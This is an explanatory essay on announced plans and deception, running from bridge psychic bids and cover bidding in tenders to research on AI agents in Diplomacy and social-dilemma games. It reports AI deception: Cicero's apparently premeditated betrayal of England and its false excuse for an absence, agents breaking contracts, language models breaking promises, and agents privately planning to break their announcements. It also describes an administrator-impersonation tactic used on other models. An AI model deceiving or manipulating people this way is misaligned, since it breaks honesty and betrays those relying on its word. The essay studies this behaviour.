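Their model concerns facts that the sender knows and can't change, so only part of it carries over to plans. It applies fairly directly to a plan that is already fixed, such as the boss's promotion decision. If the sender can still change its plan, a public announcement must also be self-committing, which here means the sender will still want to carry out the announced plan after both listeners have responded. The model also treats the sender's payoff as the sum of separate payoffs from each listener, but A's gain from B's help depends on where C has gone. A public message about a plan must still serve the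 sender with both audiences at once, but the model's exact conditions for this no longer apply.

### Surprise at the bridge table

The rules of contract bridge address almost exactly this problem. Four players form two partnerships and, before playing their cards, hold an auction in which each bid gives the bidder's partner information about the bidder's hand. The partners agree beforehand on what their bids mean. This *system* is an announced policy because it specifies what a player will bid with each kind of hand and the partnership must make it available to the opponents. The partner and the opponents learn of each bid at the same time.

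Under Law 40, reproduced in the Polish bridge federation's (PZBS) *Partnership Understandings*, bridge players may depart from their system if their partner has no more reason than the opponents to be aware of it. A deliberate, gross misstatement of one's cards is called a *psychic bid*, or psyche. According to the English Bridge Union's *White Book* (2022), a guide for tournament directors, a psyche is legitimate as long as it surprises the partner as much as the opponents.

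Bridge permits a player to make a false bid that deceives both the partner and the opponents, whether the partner gains or loses by it, but not to share the secret with the partner and hide it from the opponents. A bid that convinces the opponents that a weak hand is strong also convinces the partner, who may then bid far too high. The bidder has to accept that risk. If the partner secretly knew the bid was false, the risk would disappear and only the opponents would be deceived.

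If a player often psyches in the same situation, the partner will start to expect it, and the two will share a secret they never discussed. Law 40 therefore treats repeated deviations as part of the partnership's methods, which the partners must disclose. The World Bridge Federation's *Psychic Bidding* (2023) sets the threshold at psyches frequent enough for the partner to take the possibility into account, whether or not the partner actually does. The federation prohibits partners from explicitly agreeing to expect psyches or building safeguards for them into their system, even if they disclose this.

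A tournament director can't see what a player's partner knew, so the English Bridge Union (EBU) tells directors to look at what the partner did. If a player psyches (deliberately misrepresents their hand in the bidding) and the partner then bids as though allowing for it, the director treats this as evidence of a secret understanding. If the evidence is clear, the case is classed as red, and the director normally cancels the result, gives the opponents 60 per cent of the points and the offenders 40 per cent, and adds a penalty. If the evidence is weaker, the case is amber and the result stands, but two similar amber cases both become red. Most cases are green, meaning the director finds nothing wrong.

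Directors compare the partner's actions with those of similar players and ignore intent. This makes the rule workable, but an honest player who happens to guess right can lose points. The EBU accepts that some players will be understandably upset.

### Sham bids

In a tender, a customer invites several companies to offer a price for the same job. In *cover bidding*, a company that does not want the job agrees with a rival to submit a price too high to win. The bid is meant to give the appearance of genuine competition (OECD, 2025). The intended winner is in A's position, the company that bids to lose is a partner who knows the truth, and the customer is the third party.

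The high bid can deceive the customer without containing a false statement, so in Sobel's terms it need not be a lie. It is usually a real offer, and the company might have to do the work at that price if the customer accepted it. But it suggests that the company chose its price independently and was trying to win. Some purchasers make bidders state explicitly that they set their prices independently. Under the *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985), bidders for US government contracts certify that they have not consulted competitors about their prices, or about whether to bid, in order to restrict competition. A company that submits a cover bid with this certificate is therefore also lying.

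A company may bid high on its own initiative, and it may guess that a rival is too busy to want the job. *Apex Asphalt v OFT* (2005) concerned the line between this and illegal collusion. A roofing company had appealed against a decision by the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's competition regulator. The Competition Appeal Tribunal drew its principles from European case law, under which each company must decide its own policy independently. A company may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or seem likely to do, but it may not contact them to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans.

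The case included two contracts for work on schools in Dudley. Before the deadline, a competitor, Howard Evans, faxed Apex prices of £166,518 and £283,101. Apex submitted exactly these, and Howard Evans won both contracts with bids of £156,667 and £271,345. Apex explained that it had asked for a price because it had not had an enquiry from the council for a long time and was reluctant not to bid.

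For two contracts in Birmingham, Apex itself sent the figures to a company called Briggs, which thought them too high and did not bid. Apex argued that sending a fax was a unilateral act and involved no cooperation. The OFT replied that Briggs had learned from the fax roughly what Apex would bid. European courts had already held that contact can be unlawful if one company discloses its intentions and the other requests or merely accepts the disclosure. They also presume that companies that exchange such information and stay in the market use it, unless the companies prove otherwise.

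The harm done by a simple cover bid is less clear. In Dudley, a third company bid less than Apex for both contracts, only 2 to 3 per cent above Howard Evans. Unless that company was also colluding, Howard Evans still had to beat a real competitor, so Apex's sham bids probably had little effect on the price.

Stephan (2011) argues more generally that a cover bid has no discernible effect on the price of a particular contract unless only one serious bidder is left, and that companies mostly use cover bids to stay on a customer's list of invited bidders. He was commenting after the tribunal had just cut the fines of six construction companies by about 90 per cent because it considered the practice less serious than ordinary price-fixing. The tribunal still considered cover pricing unlawful. It said, as quoted in Mondaq's *CAT has OFT running for cover*, that the practice may deceive the customer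 about the competition for the work and can also affect future tenders.

The case for leniency is much weaker when the winner pays the losers. In March 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten companies a total of £59,334,957 for rigging bids for 19 demolition contracts. According to the CMA's *Construction firms fined nearly £60 million for breaking competition law*, five of them took part in arrangements for the winner to pay the designated losers, in one case more than £500,000, and some produced false invoices to hide this. Like B's payment to A, these payments give the losers a reason to keep their promise to bid high, when they would otherwise profit by undercutting the designated winner. The OECD notes that payments and subcontracts discourage such cheating, and that conspirators commonly monitor each other and find ways to punish it.

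Bridge and competition law use different tests because the agents are supposed to have different relationships. Bridge partners are meant to cooperate, but only through bids whose meanings the opponents can look up, so the test is whether the partner knows more about a bid than the opponents do. Companies bidding for a contract are meant to compete, so the law prohibits the contact itself. Bridge partners can usually fix a secret understanding by disclosing it to their opponents, whereas a company that tells a rival its price has already broken the law, even if the rival never uses the information. In both settings, though, a player or company acting alone is allowed to surprise everyone.

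### Is a coalition feint cooperative?

A and B cooperate with each other, and A gives up a possible gain by telling B the truth when *s* is above 3 and B has not paid for it. Whether the feint is cooperative in a broader sense depends on its effect on C. Suppose nobody would attack without the feint, and all three would get 0. With it, A and B gain 6 between them. If they only take goods from C that C values as much as they do, C loses 6 and the three agents' total is 0. If the attack also destroys goods worth 4 to C, C loses 10 and the total is −4.

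The three parties can gain overall if the site is worth less to C than to A and B. If C loses only 4, the total gain is 2. But A and B could then have offered to buy the site for 5, leaving C better off by 1 and the two of them better off by 1 between them. Deception was not needed to create the gain of 2, and mainly let A and B take all of it plus another 4 from C. This argument assumes that the parties can bargain and keep to a deal, which enemies often can't.

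Cover bidding can waste resources. Suppose that company A can do a job for 100 and company B can do it for 90. If they compete, B wins with a price of about 100 and makes a profit of 10. If they agree that it is A's turn to win, A can charge 120 and pay B 12 for a cover bid. A then makes a profit of 8, B gets 2 more than it would have earned by competing, and the customer pays 20 more. The three parties together lose 10 because the less efficient company does the work.

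Adding up payoffs treats every loss alike, and many people would object that the victim's status matters. A common argument is that if C is about to attack A and B, they may use force to stop it, so it would be odd to forbid a trick that stops it with less bloodshed. C could also have avoided the loss by not attacking. On this view, the loss to an intruder who walks into a guard's trap should count for little or nothing. Even so, the laws of war, which allow decoys and false information, forbid killing or capturing enemies by pretending to surrender, because real surrenders would otherwise become too dangerous to accept.

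Consent justifies deceiving a rival in a game. Bridge players know that an opponent may psyche, they can do it themselves, and the other side's system helps them judge what is likely. They have not agreed to play against a pair with a secret code, so their consent covers only the surprise that Law 40 permits.

A customer asks for several bids because it expects them to be independent, and a cover bid exploits that expectation. The customer has not threatened the bidders or agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed. If the customer is a public body, taxpayers bear part of the loss without having a say.

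These distinctions seem right, but coalitions are poor judges of their victims' status. Each side in a war usually calls the other the aggressor. The construction companies whose fines the tribunal cut in 2011 worked in an industry that, as Stephan reports, had long used cover pricing and widely regarded it as legitimate. The customers thought they were comparing independent prices and had not agreed to the practice.

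## What has the game Diplomacy shown about announced plans and betrayal?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and fight over 34 provinces called *supply centres*. A player who holds 18 wins. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise each other anything but don't have to keep their promises. All seven then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army needs support to overcome a defended province, and the supporting unit may belong to another player, so it is hard to get far without allies. But only one player can win outright, so every ally eventually has a reason to turn on the others.

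*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a typical message. England tells Germany that Germany can take St Petersburg from Russia if it first moves to Sweden, and promises to support that move. Germany must decide whether to believe this before it sees England's orders. Each pair of players has a private channel, so Russia doesn't see the message, and England can tell Russia something different. Researchers can later compare what England announced with what it ordered.

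### How often people lie

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 online games, each lasting more than a month, with 84 players in total. The players marked which messages they sent were lies and which they received seemed to be. They marked 842 of their own messages as lies, just under 5 per cent of the total. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, later sorted these lies by keyword and found that 286 mentioned moves such as attacks, retreats and support. By this rough count, only about one message in 60 was a lie about a move.

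Even rare lies can decide a game of Diplomacy, because a player may keep its word for years of game time and then break it once, when an ally has left a border undefended.

Recipients are poor at spotting lies. In games that Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran in 2024, people sent each other 2,276 messages and marked 45 of their own as lies. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies but caught only five of the actual lies, or about 11 per cent. They would have caught about three by marking 162 messages at random. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, so those in month-long games may do better.

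### How Cicero decided what to say

Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play the full game, including conversation, about as well as people. In 2022, it played 40 games in an online league without the other players knowing it was an AI. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

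Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose the best orders for Cicero. It also chose orders for the player Cicero was talking to, picking the ones that suited Cicero best from those the player was likely to give or would benefit from. The developers called these two sets of orders an *intent*, and the language model wrote messages to fit it. Filters then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or looked strategically unwise. Cicero recomputed its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its own orders from the latest one.

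The language model learned from about 40,000 human games with dialogue. Because people lie in Diplomacy, the developers could not simply pair each message with the orders that followed it. They trained a separate model on cases in which the player appeared to be telling the truth, and used it to estimate which orders each message announced.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing messages on the orders Cicero planned "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and its ability to coordinate. The essay *we need to talk about cicero* quotes their conclusion that the system was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a public question session, Meta, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

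The design only partly supports this claim. The planner supplied Cicero's intended orders for the current turn, but a model that imitated human players supplied the orders for later turns. A promise about next year therefore reflected what a person might plan to do, and people sometimes plan to betray their allies. Experts also judged only 93 per cent of 126 test messages consistent with the plan before filtering. Cicero could also mislead by omission, since the developers used the filters to make it less likely to reveal its attacks.

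### What Cicero told England

In *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues describe several apparent deceptions they found in records of Cicero's games. In the best known, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

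Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England and didn't just change its mind later, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it made the promise.

The order of events rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero meant what it told England and later found a better plan. A stranger one is still possible, because Cicero recomputed its plan after every message. The plan could have changed when Cicero turned to England and changed back when it returned to Germany, so each message might have matched the plan at the time. The messages alone can't show whether this happened, but the plans Cicero computed between them would.

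The promise was also conditional. Cicero said what it would do *if* somebody invaded, not what it would order that turn, so its design may not have tied the promise to any plan. If so, the language model wrote the kind of reassurance people write in that position, and the filters did not block it. It is then unclear whether Cicero deceived England by Ward and co-authors' definition, which depends on what the sender believed and intended. Park and colleagues' definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals, so it does not depend on what the planner was doing.

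Some of the other examples fit the developers' account better. As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first, so this could have been a change of plan. In another game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was plainly false, but it contradicted no planned order, so checking the message for consistency with the plan could not have caught it.

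The developers' claim is most convincing for individual messages about the current turn. But England had to rely on the whole conversation, and it lost just as much whether Cicero had planned the betrayal from the start or had failed to keep its plans consistent between conversations.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could talk. Depending on the game, those three could use ordinary language, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old human games. The most useful kind of message gained a copy only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

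They also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. The players knew that some opponents were machines. Before each round of talks, they recorded the orders they planned to give, so the experimenters could see when a message had changed someone's plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment (per cent) | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded (per cent) |
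|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Cicero to human | 0.76 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57 | 7.0 |

Cicero broke its word less often than people did and was about half as good at persuading them, which suggests that it won mainly through tactics. The games between copies of Cicero are weaker evidence of this than they look, because the copies seldom acted on each other's suggestions, so talk could have little effect. Skilful play is possible without any talk. Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game that forbids messages, and an expert player recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it raised the standard of play there.

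The figures for broken commitments are less reliable than those for persuasion. A program identified broken commitments by translating messages into orders, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. It also missed broader deceptions, such as when a human playing Italy insincerely welcomed an alliance with Turkey. Because the program looked for announcements of specific moves, the kind that Cicero's design tied most closely to its plans, the developers would expect a low rate of broken commitments. That rate is weak evidence about promises like the one to England.

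People nevertheless trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They also lied to it more, marking 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero (5.3 per cent) as lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge.

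### What a broken agreement is worth

Whether agents hold grudges matters a great deal in Diplomacy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. In one version, two agents can agree not to attack each other in the next turn. In another, they agree on exactly what each of their units will do. An agent decides which contracts to accept by simulating how the game might continue under each.

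The experimenters first made contracts binding. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and peace contracts raised the win rate by up to 56 per cent. So communication can help far more than it did among copies of Cicero, at least when it is precise and agents must keep their agreements.

The experimenters then allowed some agents to break contracts. A *simple deviator* accepts a contract and then ignores it when choosing its orders. A *conditional deviator* assumes its partner will comply and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Against agents that always kept their contracts, conditional deviators won two to three times as often, and even simple deviators had a large advantage.

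The other agents could respond in two ways. Some stopped negotiating with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called *sanctioning agents*, also tried to make it lose. If *V*ᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and *V*ⱼ is the deviator's, a sanctioning agent chooses the orders that maximise

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *α* is the weight it puts on hurting the deviator. The experimenters set *α* to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 30 per cent, while another gives them 17 and 10 per cent. An ordinary agent chooses the first. A sanctioning agent chooses the second, because 0.17 − 0.10 is greater than 0.20 − 0.30, and gives up three percentage points to do so. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

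A deviator can adapt by choosing when to break a contract, so the experimenters tuned a *learned deviator* that keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the others' ability to retaliate is small enough. Against six sanctioning agents, the best version won only 1.7 per cent more often than its opponents with peace contracts and 1.0 per cent more often with exact contracts. It kept more than 99.6 per cent of its agreements. With peace contracts, it typically waited until turn 82 to break one, in games that lasted 101 turns on average, and it won 53 per cent of the games in which it did so.

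Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. An ally who judged such a player by overall record would make the mistake that Ettinger and Jehiel describe.

The defence has weaknesses. Punishing an agent for breaking a contract reduces the punisher's own chance of winning, so an agent that keeps learning may stop punishing. Sanctioning agents may also start to break contracts. The agents also had an advantage that people lack, since a formal contract leaves no doubt about whether somebody has broken it.

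### General-purpose language models

Cicero and the agents of Kramár and colleagues were built for Diplomacy, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, published software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play without special training. To measure reliability, they had four models play France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. On average, the models broke between 35.2 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises.

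| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack jointly | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

The table gives the percentage of each type of promise that the models broke. Duffy and colleagues think the models strategically kept the promises that restricted them least. Differences in how hard the promises were to keep would produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but it must write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The models in the wider study often got support orders wrong, and the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of all orders. Since the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these betrayals were probably mistakes.

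The two left-hand columns are better evidence of betrayal, because a model rarely attacks a neighbour by forgetting something. In those columns, Kimi-K2 broke its promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference doesn't come mainly from the kinds of promise they made, since Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 per cent of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini. These estimates are rough, because judges compared on 50 messages agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

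The same study tested whether lies work on language models. A model played Turkey in a position where all six opponents considered it an enemy, and it had one round of negotiation to improve its standing using a method the experimenters assigned. Lies won over an opponent about 11 per cent of the time. Apologies also worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Posing as an administrator and telling the recipient it had to obey succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Mistral-Small, a fairly small model, controlled every opponent, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

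An agent can also use a false promise defensively. *Richelieu* (2024), which describes another player built on a language model, gives an example in which the agent played Germany and England proposed a ceasefire and a joint attack on France. The agent suspected that England wanted to draw German units away and then strike in the north. It pretended to accept, kept its forces near Belgium, and privately told France that it would stop fighting so that France could concentrate on England. England attacked Belgium and failed. The false acceptance was a coalition feint against an opponent that was itself lying, and it also benefited France. The developers chose the example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often the agent's suspicions are right.

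Later experiments use stronger models. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a persona based on historical and philosophical texts, play a variant set in China's Warring States period. Any betrayals could come from the persona as much as from the model, so their rate would not be directly comparable with the rates above.

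In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models negotiate. They used a language model to label eight tactics in human messages, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated positively with gains in supply centres over the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Winners also used the tactics more than losers with the same number of supply centres.

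These correlations make it harder to conclude from Cicero's results that talk is unimportant among people, but they don't show that talk causes success, since a player with a promising attack has more to discuss. Li and colleagues also found that language models use a different mix of tactics from people, and that training on human messages brings them closer. The eight categories don't cover whether a message was true, so a model that comes to sound more like a human negotiator could be either more or less honest than before.

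### Offers that are too good to be true

If recipients miss most lies, a program might help by examining the offer itself. The method in *Should I Trust You?* uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do after a given set of orders. It applies to messages in which a sender asks the recipient to do something and promises an action in return. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the recipient's estimated result and *S*(*x*, *y*) the sender's, where *x* is what the recipient does and *y* is what the sender does. The method calculates three numbers:

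bait = *R*(follow, keep) − *R*(own plan, keep)

switch = *R*(follow, keep) − *R*(follow, break)

edge = *S*(follow, break) − *S*(own plan, break)

The bait is what the recipient hopes to gain by accepting an honest offer. The switch is what it loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise. The edge is what a dishonest sender gains from being believed.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army away from Trieste to help elsewhere, and promises to leave Trieste alone. Italy's estimated result is 6 if it agrees and Austria keeps the promise, 5 if it sticks to its own plan and Austria leaves Trieste alone, and 3 if it agrees and Austria takes Trieste. If Austria breaks the promise, its own estimated result is 5 if Italy agreed and 3 if Italy didn't. The bait is then 1 (6 − 5), the switch 3 (6 − 3) and the edge 2 (5 − 3). A positive edge means that Austria wants Italy to believe the promise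 even if it is false, so in Farrell and Rabin's terms the promise is not self-signalling.

A classifier combines the three numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected. It flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, so its precision was 95 per cent, but it caught only 24 per cent of the lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55 per cent when asked directly, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and more than nine in ten of those it flagged were not lies. A larger model might do better.

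The classifier's one false alarm concerned Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany kept the promise, although it could have gained by breaking it. The three numbers measure how tempting a betrayal would be and how much harm it would do, and an honest ally may face the same temptation as a dishonest one.

A second test used games between people and Cicero. The classifier flagged 1.4 per cent of messages, and human reviewers who checked the players' orders confirmed 73 per cent of those flags. Nobody had marked the lies in those games, so the test could not measure how many the classifier missed.

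Of the 61 lies the program missed in the first test, 41 contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. When the experimenters corrected its reading of the other 20 by hand, it still caught only 30 per cent of all the lies. A sender that knew about the method could avoid detection by making vaguer promises, though these may also be less likely to persuade the recipient to move its army.

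## Do language-model agents follow the policies they announce?

Language-model agents often do not follow the policies they announce, though a model that breaks nearly every announcement in one game may keep nearly every one in another. Broken announcements are hard to measure in the game Diplomacy, because a judge must first decide what each message promised. In most of the experiments below, an agent announces one of a few possible actions and then chooses one, so it is easy to check whether the choice matches the announcement.

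In the most detailed of these tests, Shi and colleagues put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, the agents plan in private and then make their announcements in turn, so that each can read the earlier ones. They act after reading all the announcements. Each agent then sees what the others announced, did and earned, and rates each one's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The ratings go into the prompt for the next round's plan.

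These agents played the same six games used in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, but wrote their own announcements. Five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick played each game 20 times, giving 1,000 announcements per model in each game. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of announcements that the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaks that the agent had already stated in its private plan.

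| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Fishing | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Shared fund | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Shared effort | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 | 25.0 (75) |

GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3 and 96.7 per cent of its announcements, Claude between 0 and 61.9 per cent, and Llama between 10.1 and 98.6 per cent. Incentives explain part of this variation. In the shared-effort game, the least active member determines everyone's reward, so an agent gains nothing by making the others work harder than it does. Claude kept all 1,000 announcements in that game, and its agents earned the highest payoff the group could reach. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, a selfish diner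 wants the others to expect it to order a cheap meal.

But incentives can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude differed so much in the Diner's Dilemma. Their payoffs show that both nearly always ordered the expensive dish. Claude usually admitted it and GPT-5.2 usually did not.

### How many of the broken announcements were planned?

Across all 18 combinations, agents had already written about four in five of their breaks into their private plans. The share was about 65 per cent for GPT-5.2, 74 per cent for Claude and 93 per cent for Llama. In these cases, the agent announced one action while already planning to take another, rather than announcing an action sincerely and then finding a better one.

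The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned fewer than one in 20 of its departures from its announced policy. This may be because the game needs only one volunteer, and each agent reads the others' announcements before it acts. An agent that sincerely offers to volunteer can then safely back out if it sees that another agent has offered too.

The procedure partly explains the high share of planned breaks. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. The final prompt then repeats the agent's plan, so an agent that simply followed its notes would produce the same figures as one that schemed throughout the round.

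### Lies that gain nothing

A high rate of broken announcements does not show that anyone gained from them. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke theirs about equally often. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2. Llama agents did the reverse, and each earned 2.99, almost the 3 each would earn if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

Llama's false announcement had no obvious purpose. A diner who orders a cheap meal wants the others to do the same, and telling them to expect an expensive order can only discourage them. Llama seems to have done something similar in the El Farol game, where a crowded bar is unpleasant. Its agents announced that they would go but averaged 0.01 per round, which means they almost always stayed at home. Such an announcement might keep others away, but this helps only an agent that then goes to the bar.

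In a game with two actions, a recipient can learn as much from an agent that is wrong 98 per cent of the time as from one that is right 98 per cent of the time, because it can reverse what it hears. So these Llama agents lied, in Sobel's sense, but would not have deceived a recipient that knew how often their announcements were false. The agents did not take each other literally, since their trust ratings averaged barely above the minimum of 1.

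*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in four versions of a game that differed only in what a lie could achieve, to separate useful lies from pointless ones. Each model chose between two actions and then wrote a message in its own words to another player, who had yet to choose in the first three versions. Nothing in the prompt told the model to deceive. In the main version, one player's gain was the other's loss. In the second, both players could get their best result together, and in the third, every payoff was zero. The fourth kept the conflict of the main version but had the other player choose first, so the message came too late to affect anything. Each model played each version 144 times.

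All 18 models misreported their action in at least some versions. They generally misreported more often when a false message could help them, and models that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to misreport more. Taylor and Bergen count a false message as deception only if the sender would benefit from a recipient believing it, so they would not count Llama's announcements at dinner as deception.

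The comparison between versions is good evidence that incentives influence what these models say. The link with reasoning is weaker evidence because it is a correlation across 18 models that also differ in size and training. The models were also reporting decisions they had already made. People lied more in that position in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, and models may do the same.

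### What ten rounds change

Shi and colleagues found four patterns over time, one of which was steady lying. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama broke at least 95 per cent in every round of El Farol.

Other agents quickly became mostly honest. Every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and the rate was between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. In the shared-fund game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at the start and fewer than 10 per cent by the end.

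A third group improved more slowly. Claude went from breaking 95 per cent of its announcements to breaking 41 per cent in the fishing game, and Llama went from 72 to 10 per cent in the shared-effort game. Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma became less honest, breaking 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round, 38 per cent in the sixth, and about a third after that.

Becoming honest did not necessarily mean becoming cooperative. Claude's payoff in the Diner's Dilemma stayed at 2 as its announcements became true, so it had learned to say "expensive" and not to order cheap. The shared fund shows both possibilities. Each token an agent puts in is worth 1.5 to the group, so the average payoff is

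5 + *c*/2,

where *c* is the average number of tokens, out of five, that each agent contributes. GPT-5.2 agents averaged 5.03 in the last round, so they were giving almost nothing and saying so. Claude agents averaged 6.07, so they were giving about two tokens each. Both models had become reliable, but only Claude's reliability came with much cooperation.

Agents could all lose by believing each other's false announcements. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98 per cent of Llama agents broke their word, and every agent lost 5 in all 20 games. These results are possible only if nearly all the agents offered to volunteer and none did. An agent that trusts four other offers has a strong reason to break its own. From the second round on, at least one agent usually volunteered.

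The agents may have learned from these results, but Shi and colleagues note that the changes could also reflect rules of thumb triggered by the prompts. Each agent reads trust ratings such as "announced CHEAP but defected" before it plans again, and a model might respond to that wording without working out what it had lost through dishonesty.

### Groups of different models

In other games, Shi and colleagues placed one or two agents running one model in a group running another. The largest losses came in the Diner's Dilemma. The table gives average payoffs per round when a single outsider announced first.

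| Outsider | Other four agents | Outsider's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama did badly as an outsider among both GPT-5.2 and Claude agents, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama takes an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone says. Llama then pays part of their bill. Its payoff fell further when it spoke last, after reading all the other announcements, to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

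The gap is clear, but other figures from the experiment don't fit this explanation well. If four agents always order the expensive dish and the fifth orders the cheap one in a share *q* of rounds, the fifth averages 2 − 3.8*q* and each of the others averages 2 + 1.2*q*. Llama's payoff in the table therefore implies that it ordered cheap in about 52 per cent of rounds among Claude agents and 31 per cent among GPT-5.2 agents. Yet the Claude agents deceived the group only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the GPT-5.2 agents. If Llama had lost money by believing false promises, it should have ordered cheap more often among the GPT-5.2 agents. Llama's orders also matched the others' announcements only 52 to 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

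A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever is announced, as it did when all five copies announced the expensive one. This can't fully explain the results either, because Llama ordered the cheap dish much less often in mixed groups, perhaps in reaction to its losses. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents, which neither explanation predicts.

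Unequal payoffs don't always mean that one model is exploiting another. In El Farol, a single Claude agent that announced last among four Llama agents earned an average payoff of 8.55, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents mostly stayed at home, as they also did in all-Llama groups, so Claude had the bar to itself and its gain didn't reduce their payoffs.

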